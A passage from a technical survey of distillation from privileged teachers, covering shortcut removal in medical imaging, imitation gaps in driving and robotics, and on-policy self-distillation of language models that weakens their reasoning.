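Zapzalka and Makar divided the training data into parts and labelled each part with a teacher trained on the others, so that no teacher labelled examples it had learned from. Without this precaution, the student did much worse on the birds and the reviews. The likely reason is that a teacher that has memorised its examples returns their labels, which a student can reproduce from the background. A teacher that was always certain and right would cause the same problem. If every waterbird in the training set is on water, the teacher helps only through differences in its confidence. It might give one waterbird a probability of 0.95 and another 0.70, and the student cannot predict that difference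 from the presence of water.

The teacher also has an easier task than a model that learns from the full picture. For linear teachers, Zapzalka and Makar compare bounds on the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a class of models can fit random labels:

full picture: A√(B₁² + B₂²) / √n
mediator only: A·B₁ / √n

n is the number of training examples, A limits the size of the teacher's weights, and B₁ and B₂ limit the size of the relevant and irrelevant parts of the input. If the two parts are equally large, a teacher that receives the full input needs twice as many examples to reach the same bound.

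### A small set of clean pictures

Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh propose a method that needs only a small set of pictures without the shortcut, rather than expensive expert measurements for every training picture. In their main experiments, a teacher learned from 20% of the training pictures, all without the artificial shortcut, and the student learned from the other 80%, which contained it. The training pictures were 2,914 chest X-rays from CheXpert, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung, and 1,120 skin pictures from ISIC 2017, where the task was to separate malignant from benign lesions.

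Teacher and student have probes at their intermediate layers, and the student minimises

L = cross-entropy on the labels + Σᵢ KL(pᵢ ‖ qᵢ)

where pᵢ is the student's predicted distribution at layer i and qᵢ is the teacher's. The sum also includes the two networks' final outputs. After each pass through the data, the student's probes learn the task again while the rest of the network stays fixed.

The table gives results for shortcuts that were perfectly correlated with the label in training but equally common in both classes at test time. The AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a random diseased case a higher score than a random healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5. The sensitivity gap is the difference between the share of diseased cases found when the shortcut matches the training correlation and the share found when it contradicts it. A gap of 1 means that the classifier finds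 all the cases in one group and none in the other.

| Pictures and shortcut | AUC, clean-trained network | AUC, ordinary network | AUC, student | Gap, ordinary network | Gap, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, noise | 0.709 | 0.489 | 0.689 | 1.000 | 0.377 |
| X-rays, fixed square | 0.755 | 0.533 | 0.747 | 1.000 | 0.079 |
| X-rays, moving square | 0.752 | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.991 | 0.035 |
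| Skin, noise | 0.749 | 0.521 | 0.775 | 1.000 | 0.068 |
| Skin, fixed square | 0.809 | 0.600 | 0.777 | 0.777 | 0.034 |
| Skin, moving square | 0.808 | 0.612 | 0.805 | 0.844 | 0.074 |

The student performed nearly as well as a network trained on the full dataset without the shortcut, and it scored higher on skin images with noise. The student had trained on noisy images and that network had not, so a clean-trained reference is not an upper limit. The improvement also carried over to chest X-rays from another institution, where the students' AUC was between 0.733 and 0.763, compared with 0.737 for the clean-trained network and 0.461 to 0.688 for the ordinary networks.

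CutMix, a simpler method that pastes patches of one training picture into another, sometimes did about as well as the student. On X-rays with the moving square, it reached 0.758 and the student reached 0.761. With noise, which covers the whole picture, CutMix reached only 0.529.

To test whether the content of the teacher's guidance mattered, Boland and colleagues removed the teacher and trained the student's intermediate layers towards equal probabilities for both classes. This discourages early confidence but provides no information about disease. They also tried a teacher trained only on everyday photographs. They measured performance by AUC.

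| Pictures and shortcut | Ordinary network | Equal probabilities, no teacher | Teacher trained on everyday photographs | Clean-trained medical teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, noise | 0.489 | 0.635 | 0.633 | 0.689 |
| X-rays, fixed square | 0.533 | 0.677 | 0.660 | 0.747 |
| X-rays, moving square | 0.554 | 0.673 | 0.684 | 0.763 |
| Skin, noise | 0.521 | 0.753 | 0.727 | 0.775 |
| Skin, fixed square | 0.600 | 0.731 | 0.680 | 0.777 |
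| Skin, moving square | 0.612 | 0.696 | 0.782 | 0.807 |

Training without any teacher produced 43% to 91% of the improvement in AUC. For noise, it also left slightly smaller sensitivity gaps than the medical teacher did. The teacher's medical knowledge contributed the rest of the improvement, most noticeably for the squares. Much of the protection evidently came from preventing the early layers from becoming confident, although Boland and colleagues emphasise that the medical teacher did best.

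Another option would be to train one ordinary network on the clean and altered pictures together, so that about 80% of the diseased cases had the shortcut. Results at correlations of 75% and 85% give a rough idea of how it would perform. On X-rays, ordinary networks trained at those correlations still had sensitivity gaps between 0.39 and 0.75 for noise and the fixed square. The student's gaps were 0.38 for noise and 0.08 for the square, even with a perfect correlation. Distillation therefore seems to make better use of the clean pictures than pooling would, especially against the square.

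The benchmark methods do not include the teacher, which is the comparison a hospital would need most. If the teacher, trained on about 580 clean X-rays, already had an AUC of 0.75, the other 2,300 would have added nothing. The student's performance improved as the teacher's training set grew from 5% to 20% of the data, as one would expect if the student mainly copied the teacher. Even 5%, only 56 skin images, reduced the bias considerably.

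These experiments used artificial shortcuts, and the shortcut was balanced in the validation images used to decide when to stop training. Boland and colleagues removed the advantage of balanced validation data in a test on synthetic brain scans, where subtle deformations accompanied the disease label with a prevalence of 65% in all parts of the data. The student's sensitivity gap was significantly smaller than an ordinary network's, but still larger than that of a network trained on scans without the deformations.

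### Which layers to match

Boland and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to matching the teacher's intermediate layers. When the student matched only the teacher's final output, its AUC on X-rays with the fixed square fell from 0.747 to 0.640 and the sensitivity gap rose from 0.08 to 0.66. Matching five randomly chosen layers worked about as well as matching all 17.

Matching more layers changed both where the student was matched to the teacher and how strongly. Each matched layer added a term of equal weight to the loss, so a student that matched five layers and the output had six terms rewarding agreement with the teacher and one rewarding agreement with the labels, which the shortcut predicts perfectly. A student that matched only the output had one of each. Giving that student's output-matching term six times the weight would show whether the location of the matching matters or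 only its total strength. The method certainly did not rely on a careful choice of layers, since the experimenters drew them separately for teacher and student in each pass, and the paired layers often came from different depths.

Matching deep layers worked better in a study without a planted shortcut. In *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (2023), Ojha, Li and colleagues tested whether students learned to ignore changes in colour. Students that matched the teacher's middle-layer features learned less of this invariance than those that matched its deeper features or final scores. They suggest that the layers after the matched one remain free to behave differently from the teacher's. This result is compatible with Boland's because Boland's students always matched the final output as well. Matching middle layers may help when added to output matching, even if it is a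 poor substitute for it.

### Invariances and biases pass through the same channel

Distillation can pass a teacher's insensitivity to colour on to its student. Ojha and colleagues trained a teacher on pictures with randomly altered colours, then distilled it into a student that saw only pictures with their original colours. They measured how often each model gave the same answer for a picture and a recoloured copy. The teacher did so for 92.5% of the pictures, an independently trained student for 71.3% and the distilled student for 82.1%. Distillation therefore closed about half the gap between the independently trained student and the teacher. Distilling from a teacher without the colour training produced a much smaller gain, so most of the improvement came from the teacher's colour training.

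Students also inherited weaknesses from their teachers. Ojha and colleagues altered images to fool a teacher, then tested the successful ones on students that had not been used to design them. The images fooled an independent student 44.2% of the time and distilled students 48% to 52% of the time. In a check with another pair of networks, images designed to fool an unrelated network affected both kinds of student about equally. The distilled students had therefore picked up some of their teacher's particular weakness. The inheritance was partial, as it was for the attention patterns that survived oracle transfer in visual question answering.

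In a third experiment, the models classified gender from photographs of faces. The independent student was about equally accurate for all racial groups. The teacher was more accurate on average but did relatively badly on one group. Distillation raised the student's overall accuracy but helped that group less, so the student became less fair even though its own training pictures had not changed.

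A clean-trained teacher can likewise pass on a shortcut that the curators of its data missed. Boland and colleagues added the shortcut to a few of the teacher's images of collapsed lungs. With the moving square in 15% of them, the student still did about as well as a clean-trained network, but with noise or the fixed square, 5% was enough to make the student noticeably worse. They attribute the difference to what Hermann and colleagues call availability, or how easily a network can extract a feature, which is higher for noise and the fixed square. They advise first removing the most conspicuous marks, such as treatment devices and hospital logos, from the teacher's data.

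### Why an invariant teacher can have a biased student

A student can also learn a shortcut that its teacher does not use. Suppose the teacher scores a picture as 2s, where s measures the shape of the animal, and ignores the background b. The student's score is αs + βb. If b = s in every picture used for distillation, the student's score becomes (α + β)s, which matches the teacher's whenever α + β = 2. The student could therefore ignore the background as the teacher does (α = 2, β = 0) or rely on it entirely (α = 0, β = 2).

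Ojha and colleagues use a similar linear model to explain why a student recovers its teacher's decision boundary. Their proof requires enough linearly independent examples, and a perfect correlation between shape and background violates that condition. Adding a single picture with b ≠ s would force β to be zero. The picture would not need a human label, because the teacher can supply the score.

Wu, Lubana and colleagues (2024) tested this possibility in *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?* using pictures that combined up to three clues to the class: a photograph of an object, a picture of a piece of clothing and the position of a box of random pixels. They counted a model as relying on a clue if changing only that clue changed the model's answer. They trained a teacher on each of the seven combinations of clues and distilled each teacher into a student on each combination,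 which gave 49 teacher-student pairs for each loss function.

With the usual loss, which matches only the output probabilities, students favoured the simplest clue. If the box was informative in both the teacher's and the student's pictures, the student learned to use it almost perfectly and neglected the photograph. A student could also learn to use the clothing from a teacher that had never needed it, as long as the clothing was correlated with the box in the distillation pictures. The teacher used the box to answer correctly, and the student reproduced those answers using the clothing. High agreement on such pictures would not have shown that the two relied on different clues.

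One alternative is Jacobian matching, which also penalises differences in how the two models' outputs respond to small changes in the input. In the linear example, the teacher's response is (2, 0) and the student's is (α, β), so matching them gives α = 2 and β = 0. The student then ignores the background completely, even if shape and background always agree. On real pictures, students tended to pick up slightly more of what only the teacher's data contained and slightly less of what only their own data contained. The method is probably limited because a model's response to tiny pixel changes is a poor guide to its response when the whole background changes.

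The student's outputs matched the teacher's most closely under a contrastive loss, which trains the student to produce internal representations that identify the teacher's representation of the same picture. This loss also suppressed the box when only the student or only the teacher had trained with the box. However, it slowed learning and carried an accuracy penalty of around 40% after a fixed number of passes, which longer training might reduce. No loss perfectly transferred the teacher's way of classifying.

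Architecture also mattered. Ojha and colleagues found that convolutional networks, the older type of image classifier, picked up properties less readily from a transformer than from another convolutional network. A difference in size was less of an obstacle. In Boland's experiments, a small convolutional teacher protected larger students of the same general type from the shortcut.

The distillation data had the clearest effect in another experiment by Wu and colleagues, which used bit strings instead of images. The teacher had learned a difficult rule, and some of the student's examples also contained an easy cue that gave the same answer. The student always learned the difficult rule eventually, unless every example contained the cue. It took longer when more examples contained the cue. Jacobian matching sped up the learning, but only if some examples lacked the cue.

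## Driving and robotics: students of experts that see the full scene

A driving program's steering affects what it sees next, whereas an image classifier's answer has no effect on the next picture. A small steering error can therefore put the car in a position that no training example covers, where the next error is likely to be larger. A privileged expert that reads the simulator's exact state can help by supplying the right steering for any position. But some of the expert's actions depend on things the student cannot see, and imitating those actions causes a different problem.

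### Learning to act before learning to see

*Learning by Cheating* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) trained a car to drive by camera in CARLA, a simulator of urban traffic. Training began with about four hours of recorded driving by a hand-written autopilot that reads the simulator's internal state. A privileged teacher network then learned to reproduce this driving from a bird's-eye map of the lanes, traffic lights, vehicles and pedestrians around the car. The teacher outputs waypoints, the next positions the car should pass through, and a conventional controller turns them into steering, throttle and braking. A student network then learned to minimise the distance between its waypoints and the teacher's, using the image from one forward-facing camera, the car's speed and a command such as "turn left".

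Unlike recordings, the teacher can supply waypoints for any position the student reaches through its own driving. It can also supply them for every command at once, so the student can learn to turn left, turn right and go straight from one picture of a junction. Chen and colleagues tested the two abilities separately in an unfamiliar town and unfamiliar weather.

| Training of the camera student | Routes completed (%) |
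|---|---|
| Directly from the autopilot's recordings | 20 |
| Privileged teacher, recorded positions, one command | 16 |
| Privileged teacher, student's own driving, one command | 64 |
| Privileged teacher, recorded positions, all commands | 96 |
| Privileged teacher, student's own driving, all commands | 100 |

The improvement came from the extra situations and commands for which the teacher could supply waypoints. A teacher with a perfect map brought no benefit by itself. The map made it easy to train a teacher that could supply the extra waypoints, because Chen and colleagues could shift and rotate the map to simulate a car that had strayed from its lane. The ablation does not isolate what the map contributed, because it has no teacher that supplies the same extra waypoints from camera images.

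Chen and colleagues also compared the student with its teacher on a later version of the simulator. On empty roads in unfamiliar weather, the student completed 70% of routes and the teacher 100%. The teacher's map looks the same in any weather, which suggests that the gap comes from the student's vision. In dense traffic and familiar weather, the student completed 51%, the teacher 46% and the autopilot 60%. Compared only with the teacher, the student would seem to have nothing left to learn in those conditions, although both failed on about half the routes.

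### The imitation gap

*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) defines the imitation gap as the difference between a privileged teacher's behaviour and the behaviour a student learns by imitating it. The paper proves that the averaging result also holds for actions, so the best imitator averages the teacher's actions over all the situations that look the same to the student. That average can be a bad policy for a robot, because the robot could often act to find out which situation it is in.

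Suppose a robot stands in front of two closed doors and may open one. A goal worth 10 points is behind the left door half the time and behind the right door half the time. A sign on the wall behind the robot shows which door is correct, but the robot loses 1 point if it turns around to read it. The expert is given the goal's location, so it walks straight to the correct door and scores 10. The student sees only the doors. In its training examples, the expert chooses left half the time and right half the time, so the student learns to choose each door with probability 1/2 and scores 5 on average. A robot that read the sign first would score 9.

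The student never learns to turn round because the expert never needs to. If the student gives turning round a probability of q and divides the rest equally between the doors, its expected cross-entropy loss is

−log[(1 − q)/2]

This is smallest at q = 0, so training discourages looking. More demonstrations don't change that. Asking the expert for advice while the student acts worked very well for Chen and colleagues, but it doesn't help here, because in front of the doors the expert still advises opening one of them. Of the expert's five-point lead, one point comes from the student not seeing the goal, and the other four come from imitating an expert that does see it.

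*A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) gives a more practical example. People picking fruit judge ripeness partly by touch. A robot with only a camera should turn a doubtful fruit to inspect it from all sides, but demonstrations by people who can feel the fruit will not show that behaviour.

In one test, Weihs and colleagues had agents choose among doors. A door with a combination lock always held a reward of 1. Among the unlocked doors, one held a reward of 2 and each of the others held a penalty of 2. The expert always opened the best door. Students trained by pure imitation scored −0.59 on average because they picked unlocked doors at random. Agents trained only by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) scored 0. Weihs and colleagues' method, ADVISOR, scored 1, the most an agent can expect without knowing which door is best.

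ADVISOR trains an auxiliary policy purely by imitation and measures the KL divergence d between the teacher's action probabilities and the auxiliary policy's. The main student's loss in each situation is then

w · (imitation loss) + (1 − w) · (reinforcement learning loss), with w = exp(−αd)

where α is a positive constant. If the auxiliary policy can reproduce the teacher's action, d is near zero and the student imitates. In front of the two doors d would be log 2, however long the auxiliary policy trained, and the student would learn more from reward. After reading the sign, it could imitate again. The divergence therefore helps locate the moments at which the teacher's actions depend on information the student lacks, although an auxiliary policy that has not finished learning will also diverge.

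### Steering by the route

Students can also follow a cue in their own input instead of learning what determined the expert's actions. Driving programs in CARLA usually receive the route as a series of target points, which are coordinates in the centre of the lane, about 30 metres apart on average. The expert's recorded path always passes through them. Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, forced cars out of their lanes and found that the planned path then ran towards the nearest target point. This brought the car back into its lane if the point was close, but if the point lay beyond a bend, the car could cut the corner and enter the opposing lane.

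This shortcut was also useful. When Jaeger and colleagues replaced the target points, which are coordinates taken from a map, with commands such as "turn right", the share of the route completed fell from 84% to 56%. The driving score, which multiplies route completion by a penalty for infractions and has a maximum of 100, fell from 39 to 32. Much of the apparent lane-keeping skill had depended on the map coordinates.

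Poor perception does not explain the cut corners. The network also had to draw an overhead map of the surrounding road from its sensors, and in one example where it steered off course, the map was quite accurate. The original design averaged the visual features over all locations before choosing a path, which discarded much of the information about where things were. When Jaeger and colleagues replaced the averaging with attention to individual locations, the driving score rose from 39 to 43 and collisions with fixed objects fell from 1.04 to 0.55 per kilometre. Training on images from shifted and rotated cameras then raised the score to 49 and reduced those collisions to 0.10 per kilometre. The driving scores varied by 6 to 9 points between training runs, so the collision rates are the clearer evidence.

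In one case from the same experiments, averaging the expert's actions helps. The expert drove at one of four speeds (0, 7, 18 or 29 km/h), and the student often chose a speed in between, for example when approaching a green light that might turn red. One version of the student estimated the probability of each speed. Driving at the most likely speed gave a score of 40 and 1.25 collisions with vehicles per kilometre, while driving at the probability-weighted average gave a score of 50 and 0.83 collisions per kilometre. An intermediate speed is a reasonable response to uncertainty about traffic, whereas a choice between two doors has no intermediate option.

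### Shortcuts despite perfect input

Training on perfect input does not always give a model less reason to learn shortcuts, although the visual question answering experiments suggested that it might. *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) describes a counterexample, a driving model that receives the exact positions of vehicles, pedestrians, traffic lights and other objects. The model learned from PDM-Lite, a rule-based expert, and slightly outscored it on the Longest6 v2 benchmark (74.7 against 73).

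Gerstenecker and colleagues then moved objects around in the model's input. When they shifted a construction site to the opposite lane, PlanT still planned a path around it, as if it blocked the car's own lane. When they removed the traffic cones but left the large warning sign, the model no longer avoided the obstacle. They also rotated the car while oncoming traffic blocked the way past an obstacle. At about 10 to 15 degrees, the predicted speed abruptly rose to normal driving speed.

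PDM-Lite begins to turn into the opposite lane only when that lane is free, and the training data contained only successful manoeuvres, so a car that had already turned almost always had a clear road ahead. PlanT's prediction had come to depend on the car's own angle instead of the traffic that determined the expert's decision. PlanT's input included the oncoming cars, so missing information cannot explain the error. Comparing PlanT with a camera-based model that relied on the same shortcut would not reveal the problem.

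Perfect input still helped with the diagnosis, because moving one object in a list is much easier than producing a realistic camera image with that object moved. Gerstenecker and colleagues caution that some of the failures may be specific to CARLA or PDM-Lite, but they expect camera-based models trained on the same demonstrations to have similar problems.

### Changing the expert

If some demonstrations depend on what the student cannot see, one remedy is to restrict the expert. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth et al., 2025) identifies three mismatches between the expert PDM-Lite and its students. The expert reacts to road users hidden from the student's sensors. It receives exact speeds and accelerations, so it can pass other vehicles with margins too small for a student that has to estimate those values. It also follows a detailed route, while the student receives one target point at a time.

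Nguyen and colleagues rewrote the expert to ignore road users and traffic lights outside the student's camera view. It also drives more slowly at night and in heavy rain, brakes for visible hazards nearby without relying on precise predictions of a collision, and leaves more room for oncoming traffic when turning. They trained an existing student on the same amount of data from each expert, then changed how the student received its route. The table shows driving scores after each successive change. Routes are about 2 kilometres long on Longest6 v2 and about 150 metres on Bench2Drive.

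| Version of the student | Longest6 v2 | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| Original expert | 22.5 | 83.6 |
| Restricted expert | 34.1 | 84.9 |
| Target point processed together with the scene | 40.7 | 87.3 |
| Previous, current and next target points | 42.1 | 89.3 |

Even without the extra information, the restricted expert scored 73 on Longest6 v2, the same as the original, and its student gained more than 11 points. Comparing the experts' own scores would therefore not have revealed the better teacher. However, the main comparison changed all the rules at once, so it does not separate the effect of hiding unseen road users from the effect of driving more cautiously.

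The changes to the route input addressed the target-point shortcut. In the original design, a small network adjusted the planned path towards the target point after the rest of the model had processed the scene. If the point lay in an adjacent lane, the car could steer aggressively towards it and ignore the traffic. Nguyen and colleagues removed this step and supplied the target point alongside the visual features. The cars then strayed from their routes more often, because they no longer snapped back to the target points after an error.

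With more data, more sensors and a larger network, the final student scored 62 on Longest6 v2. On Bench2Drive it scored 95.2 against the restricted expert's 96.8, but it completed 86.8% of routes without an infraction, compared with the expert's 96.6%. Nguyen and colleagues attribute much of the remaining gap to the limits of learning from recordings, including errors that accumulate as the car drives.

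Their rules were specific to driving, but a teacher that learns from rewards can adapt to its student automatically. *Student-Informed Teacher Training* (2024) reduces the teacher's reward for actions the student cannot imitate. *RAIL* (2026) restricts the teacher to a representation that the student can recover from its own observations. In the two-door example, such a teacher would not have the goal's location at the start. It would have to read the sign to earn the higher reward, and the student could imitate that.

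Changes other than hiding information can also help. Song, Rohatgi and Singh (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, found in simulated locomotion that an expert trained with additional motor noise could be a better teacher than one trained for the exact conditions the student would face.

### Estimating what the student cannot measure

A student can learn to estimate some hidden conditions from the traces they leave in its own experience. *RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) used this approach for a four-legged robot. In simulation, a walking policy received a list e of 17 numbers describing conditions such as friction, payload and motor strength. An encoder μ compressed them into eight numbers, z = μ(e), and reinforcement learning trained the encoder and the policy together.

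A real robot cannot measure e directly. But if it commands a leg to move and the ground is slippery, the leg's actual movement will differ from the command. A second network φ therefore estimates z from the robot's states and actions over the last half second:

ẑ = φ(last 50 states and actions)

Training minimises the squared distance between ẑ and z, and z is available in simulation. Kumar and colleagues collected the training data by having the simulated robot walk using φ's estimates, starting with an untrained φ. The robot often walked badly as a result, so φ also learned to estimate conditions after mistakes. On the real robot, the same walking policy uses ẑ in place of z.

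The robot walked on sand, mud, hiking trails and tall grass without a failure in any trial. It succeeded in 70% of trials going down steps on a trail and in 80% on piles of cement and pebbles, although it had not trained on stairs or sinking ground. The estimate did not need to identify the friction or payload correctly, because φ does not have to distinguish between combinations of conditions that require the same change in gait. Walking also produces the evidence the estimate needs, whereas the robot at the doors has to take an extra action to get it. *PTLD* (2026) describes a similar approach for robot hands, where a student learns to match an oracle's actions or internal encoding from a history of sensor readings.

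Reconstructing the entire privileged input can work much less well than imitating the teacher. Chen and colleagues trained one network to draw the bird's-eye map from the camera image and another to drive from the drawn map. This system completed 30% to 39% of routes, or 58% to 65% when the training data included disturbed driving. The student that imitated the teacher's waypoints completed 100%. When a view was slightly unfamiliar, the first network drew a wrong map, and the driving network failed on it. By contrast, Kumar and colleagues' φ had to estimate only eight numbers, which training had chosen for their effect on the robot's actions.

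*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) gives theoretical conditions under which estimation of this kind can succeed. If the history reveals the hidden condition and the student can recover from its early mistakes, a student trained to imitate the expert on its own experience can match or nearly match the expert's average performance over a long period. If the history cannot reveal the condition, the student needs either more sensors or a response that is acceptable under every possible condition, as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) advises.

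### A fair reference for a student with fewer sensors

An expert's safe run shows that the road, traffic and car allow one, but not how a driver with one camera should approach a blind corner. An expert that receives the positions of everything behind the corner can take it at full speed if the road is clear. The student can't see behind the corner, so it should slow down, even though this makes its driving less like the expert's and may lower its score.

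The expert's lead also does not measure the value of its extra information. *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) compared PLUTO, a planner that receives exact object positions and maps, with VAD, a camera-based model. PLUTO's driving score was 64.7 and VAD's was 44.3. Giving PLUTO the features from VAD's perception system lowered its score only to 61.4, and giving VAD the exact information raised its score only to 48.8. Changing how VAD represented its path, weighted its training losses and filtered detected objects raised its score to 56.4 with cameras alone. Most of the 20-point difference therefore came from the design and training of the two models. The absolute scores call for some caution because *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) found that Bench2Drive results also depend on how the benchmark supplies the target point.

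A fairer reference is the best policy available to an agent with the student's own sensors, including any actions it can take to gather information. In the two-door example, that policy scores 9. Weihs and colleagues calculated the optimal policy for agents with limited vision searching for a goal in a small grid. Students came close to this optimum when their teacher could see exactly as far as they could, but did much worse when the teacher could see even slightly further.

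Nobody can calculate the optimum for city driving. Nguyen and colleagues' restricted expert is a closer reference than the original, but it still receives exact positions and speeds for everything in the camera's view. It also follows hand-written rules that a better driver might improve on, so it is not a strict upper limit.

An agent trained by reward on the student's inputs gives a lower bound on how well the student could perform with its sensors. If this agent outperforms the student, the sensors cannot explain the gap between them. In one of Weihs and colleagues' tests, agents had to find a given type of object in a simulated home. Agents trained only to imitate a privileged expert succeeded in 13.6% of attempts, while those trained only by reinforcement learning succeeded in 31.6%. The imitators' success rate could therefore have been at least 18 percentage points higher with the same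 sensors.

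## Language models: what a student learns from a copy that has read the solution

The camera student in CARLA learned best when its teacher supplied waypoints for positions the student had reached through its own driving. On-policy self-distillation applies the same idea to language models. The student writes a response to a problem, and a copy of the same model that is also given the worked solution scores the response piece by piece. The method needs no larger model, and its feedback is far more detailed than that of ordinary reinforcement learning, which gives one reward per response. Several research groups reported fast gains with it in early 2026. On mathematics, however, it often makes models worse, and some students trained this way refer to solutions they were never given.

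### Scoring one token

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. In on-policy self-distillation, the student first receives the problem x and writes a response y. A copy of the student then receives x, the solution c and the student's response. For each position t, the copy calculates the probability of every possible next token after the student's text up to that point, y_<t. The copy writes no response of its own, as *On Repulsive and Attractive Teachers* (2026) explains. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the copy's, and the student writes new responses.

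Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, write the loss as

L = Σₜ KL( S(· | x, y_<t) ‖ T(· | x, c, y_<t) )

where S is the student and T is the copy. T stays fixed during each update, so only the student moves. This is the reverse form of the KL divergence. In their experiments, Kim and colleagues used a symmetrical variant, which averages the divergences of the two distributions from their midpoint.

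Suppose the student has just written "17 × 24 = 408", which is correct, and only three tokens can follow.

| Next token | Student | Copy with the solution |
|---|---|---|
| So | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Wait | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Now | 0.10 | 0.07 |

The divergence at this position is 0.60 log(0.60/0.90) + 0.30 log(0.30/0.03) + 0.10 log(0.10/0.07) ≈ 0.48, mainly because of "Wait". The copy has 408 in its solution and no reason to check, so training makes "Wait" less likely and "So" more likely. But the student has no solution to consult. If it learns to move on after every multiplication, it will also move on after a wrong one. An ideal copy would favour "Wait" whenever the student had made a mistake. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) examines whether real copies recognise mistakes.

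### Fewer doubts with the solution in view

Kim and colleagues first measured how seeing a solution changes a model's writing. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, 100 mathematics problems that it had solved in one-eighth to one-half of its attempts. The full solutions were earlier correct responses, including the long reasoning before the final write-up. They measured expressed uncertainty by counting occurrences of ten words, including "wait", "hmm", "maybe" and "perhaps".

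| What the model received with the problem | Score | Length in tokens | Uncertainty words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.30 | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| The final write-up only | 0.78 | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| A response that the model had written from the full solution | 0.95 | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| The full solution | 0.98 | 1,873 | 8.8 |

The change in style is more informative than the score of 0.98, which doesn't show better reasoning because the answer was in the prompt. Responses written from the full solution were a seventh as long and had a twentieth as many uncertainty words, so the rate of such words fell from 14 to about 5 per thousand tokens. The average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities also fell, from 0.385 to 0.218, so the model was less uncertain about each next token as well as expressing less doubt. Asking it to solve the problem from scratch and to include as much uncertainty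 as possible raised the count of uncertainty words only from 8.8 to 31.4.

### Correct responses that make a student worse

Next, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the model, without the solutions, on 800 correct responses of each kind. The table shows its accuracy in percent on four mathematics benchmarks, the hardest of which is AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 |
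|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.79 | 37.92 | 89.06 | 92.19 |
| Unguided responses | 51.04 | 40.00 | 87.66 | 90.93 |
| Responses written from the solution | 20.21 | 12.71 | 57.03 | 65.52 |

Every response in both sets was correct, so the damage must have come from how the responses reached their answers. The two sets differed in length as well as in expressed doubt, with guided responses averaging about 2,000 tokens and unguided ones about 12,000. A model that writes with the solution in view can also leave out steps that the student needs. The experiment shows that training on guided responses harms the student, but it does not show which property of the responses causes the harm.

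On-policy self-distillation had a similar effect, although the student now learned from scores on its own responses. The baseline was GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning in which a model writes several responses to each problem and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. GRPO raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 54.7% to 56.0%, while self-distillation with full solutions lowered it by about 40% of its original value. The relative drop was 12% for the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, an open-weight model family, and 46% for the 1.7-billion-parameter version. Giving the copy only the final write-up reduced the DeepSeek model's drop in accuracy but did not eliminate it.

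The original paper on this form of self-distillation reported gains in mathematics. Kim and colleagues point out that its students answered without extended reasoning while their copies used it, so the students could have learned a better way of working from the copies as well as being influenced by the solution. When Kim and colleagues repeated this setup with the small Qwen model, accuracy rose at first and then steadily fell. When both the student and the copy used extended reasoning, accuracy fell from the start.

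One AIME problem illustrates what a trained student can miss. The task is to count the ways to fill a grid of two rows and three columns with digits so that the two numbers read across add up to 999 and the three numbers read down add up to 99. The first condition forces the two digits in every column to add up to 9. The self-distilled model used only this condition, multiplied the ten choices for each of the three columns and answered 1,000. The model trained with GRPO worked out from the second condition that the top row must also add up to 8, which leaves 45 possibilities, and then checked this against the example in the problem.

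### Why the copy's confidence survives averaging

An exact teacher would predict how the student's own unaided reasoning tends to continue on problems with the given solution, including its hesitations. The best student of such a teacher would end up with what it could have learned from ordinary labels, so self-distillation should be harmless at worst. But the copy continues the text as a writer who has the solution would, so it is not an exact teacher.

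Many of the copy's preferences, such as whether to factor an equation or substitute a variable, depend on the particular solution it has read. These preferences largely cancel out when averaged over many solutions. But the copy gives "Wait" a lower probability with nearly every solution, so that preference remains in the average. Kim and colleagues' measurements fit this account. The mean divergence between student and copy was 0.076 across common tokens, but 0.516 where the student had written "Hmm". The divergence was well above the mean for every uncertainty word they measured.

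The problem resembles that of the robot in front of two doors, which never learned to read the sign because its expert did not need to. Checking a calculation also gathers information, and the copy rarely needs to do it. The parallel is incomplete because a mathematics problem determines its own answer, so unlimited reasoning could recover every fact in the solution. But the student has to write that reasoning out, including false starts, and training discourages it from doing so. Robert and Qader also compare self-distillation with the robotics experiments, and conclude that the kind of privileged information causes the harm, not self-distillation itself.

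Kim and colleagues kept the copy's parameters fixed at their starting values. When they instead moved those parameters slowly toward the student's, responses shortened faster and accuracy fell further. They describe this as a feedback loop in which a more confident student produces a more confident copy.

### Penalising the words themselves

To test whether the loss of expressed doubt causes any of the decline, Kim and colleagues trained a model with GRPO but penalised the ten uncertainty words. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage A, which is positive if the response did better than average. In the modified version, each uncertainty word received

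Ã = min(A, −0.5)

so training discouraged these words even in correct responses. The model's responses became shorter and its accuracy fell, though less than under self-distillation. Kim and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from the many other ways of expressing doubt, which a list of ten words does not cover.

This is the best evidence that suppressing doubt can do harm by itself, because it involved neither the copy nor its solution. It doesn't show how much of the damage from self-distillation has the same cause. The penalty also disrupted training on successful responses. Penalising ten equally common words unrelated to doubt would show how much harm that disruption does by itself.

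More doubt does not guarantee better reasoning either. In *The Many Faces of On-Policy Distillation*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a student with a separate, larger teacher and an approximate version of the reverse divergence. The student's responses grew longer and filled with "wait" and "but", and by step 1,000 it was writing almost nothing except "maybe". The researchers traced this to a bias in the approximation.

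### Why chemistry improved

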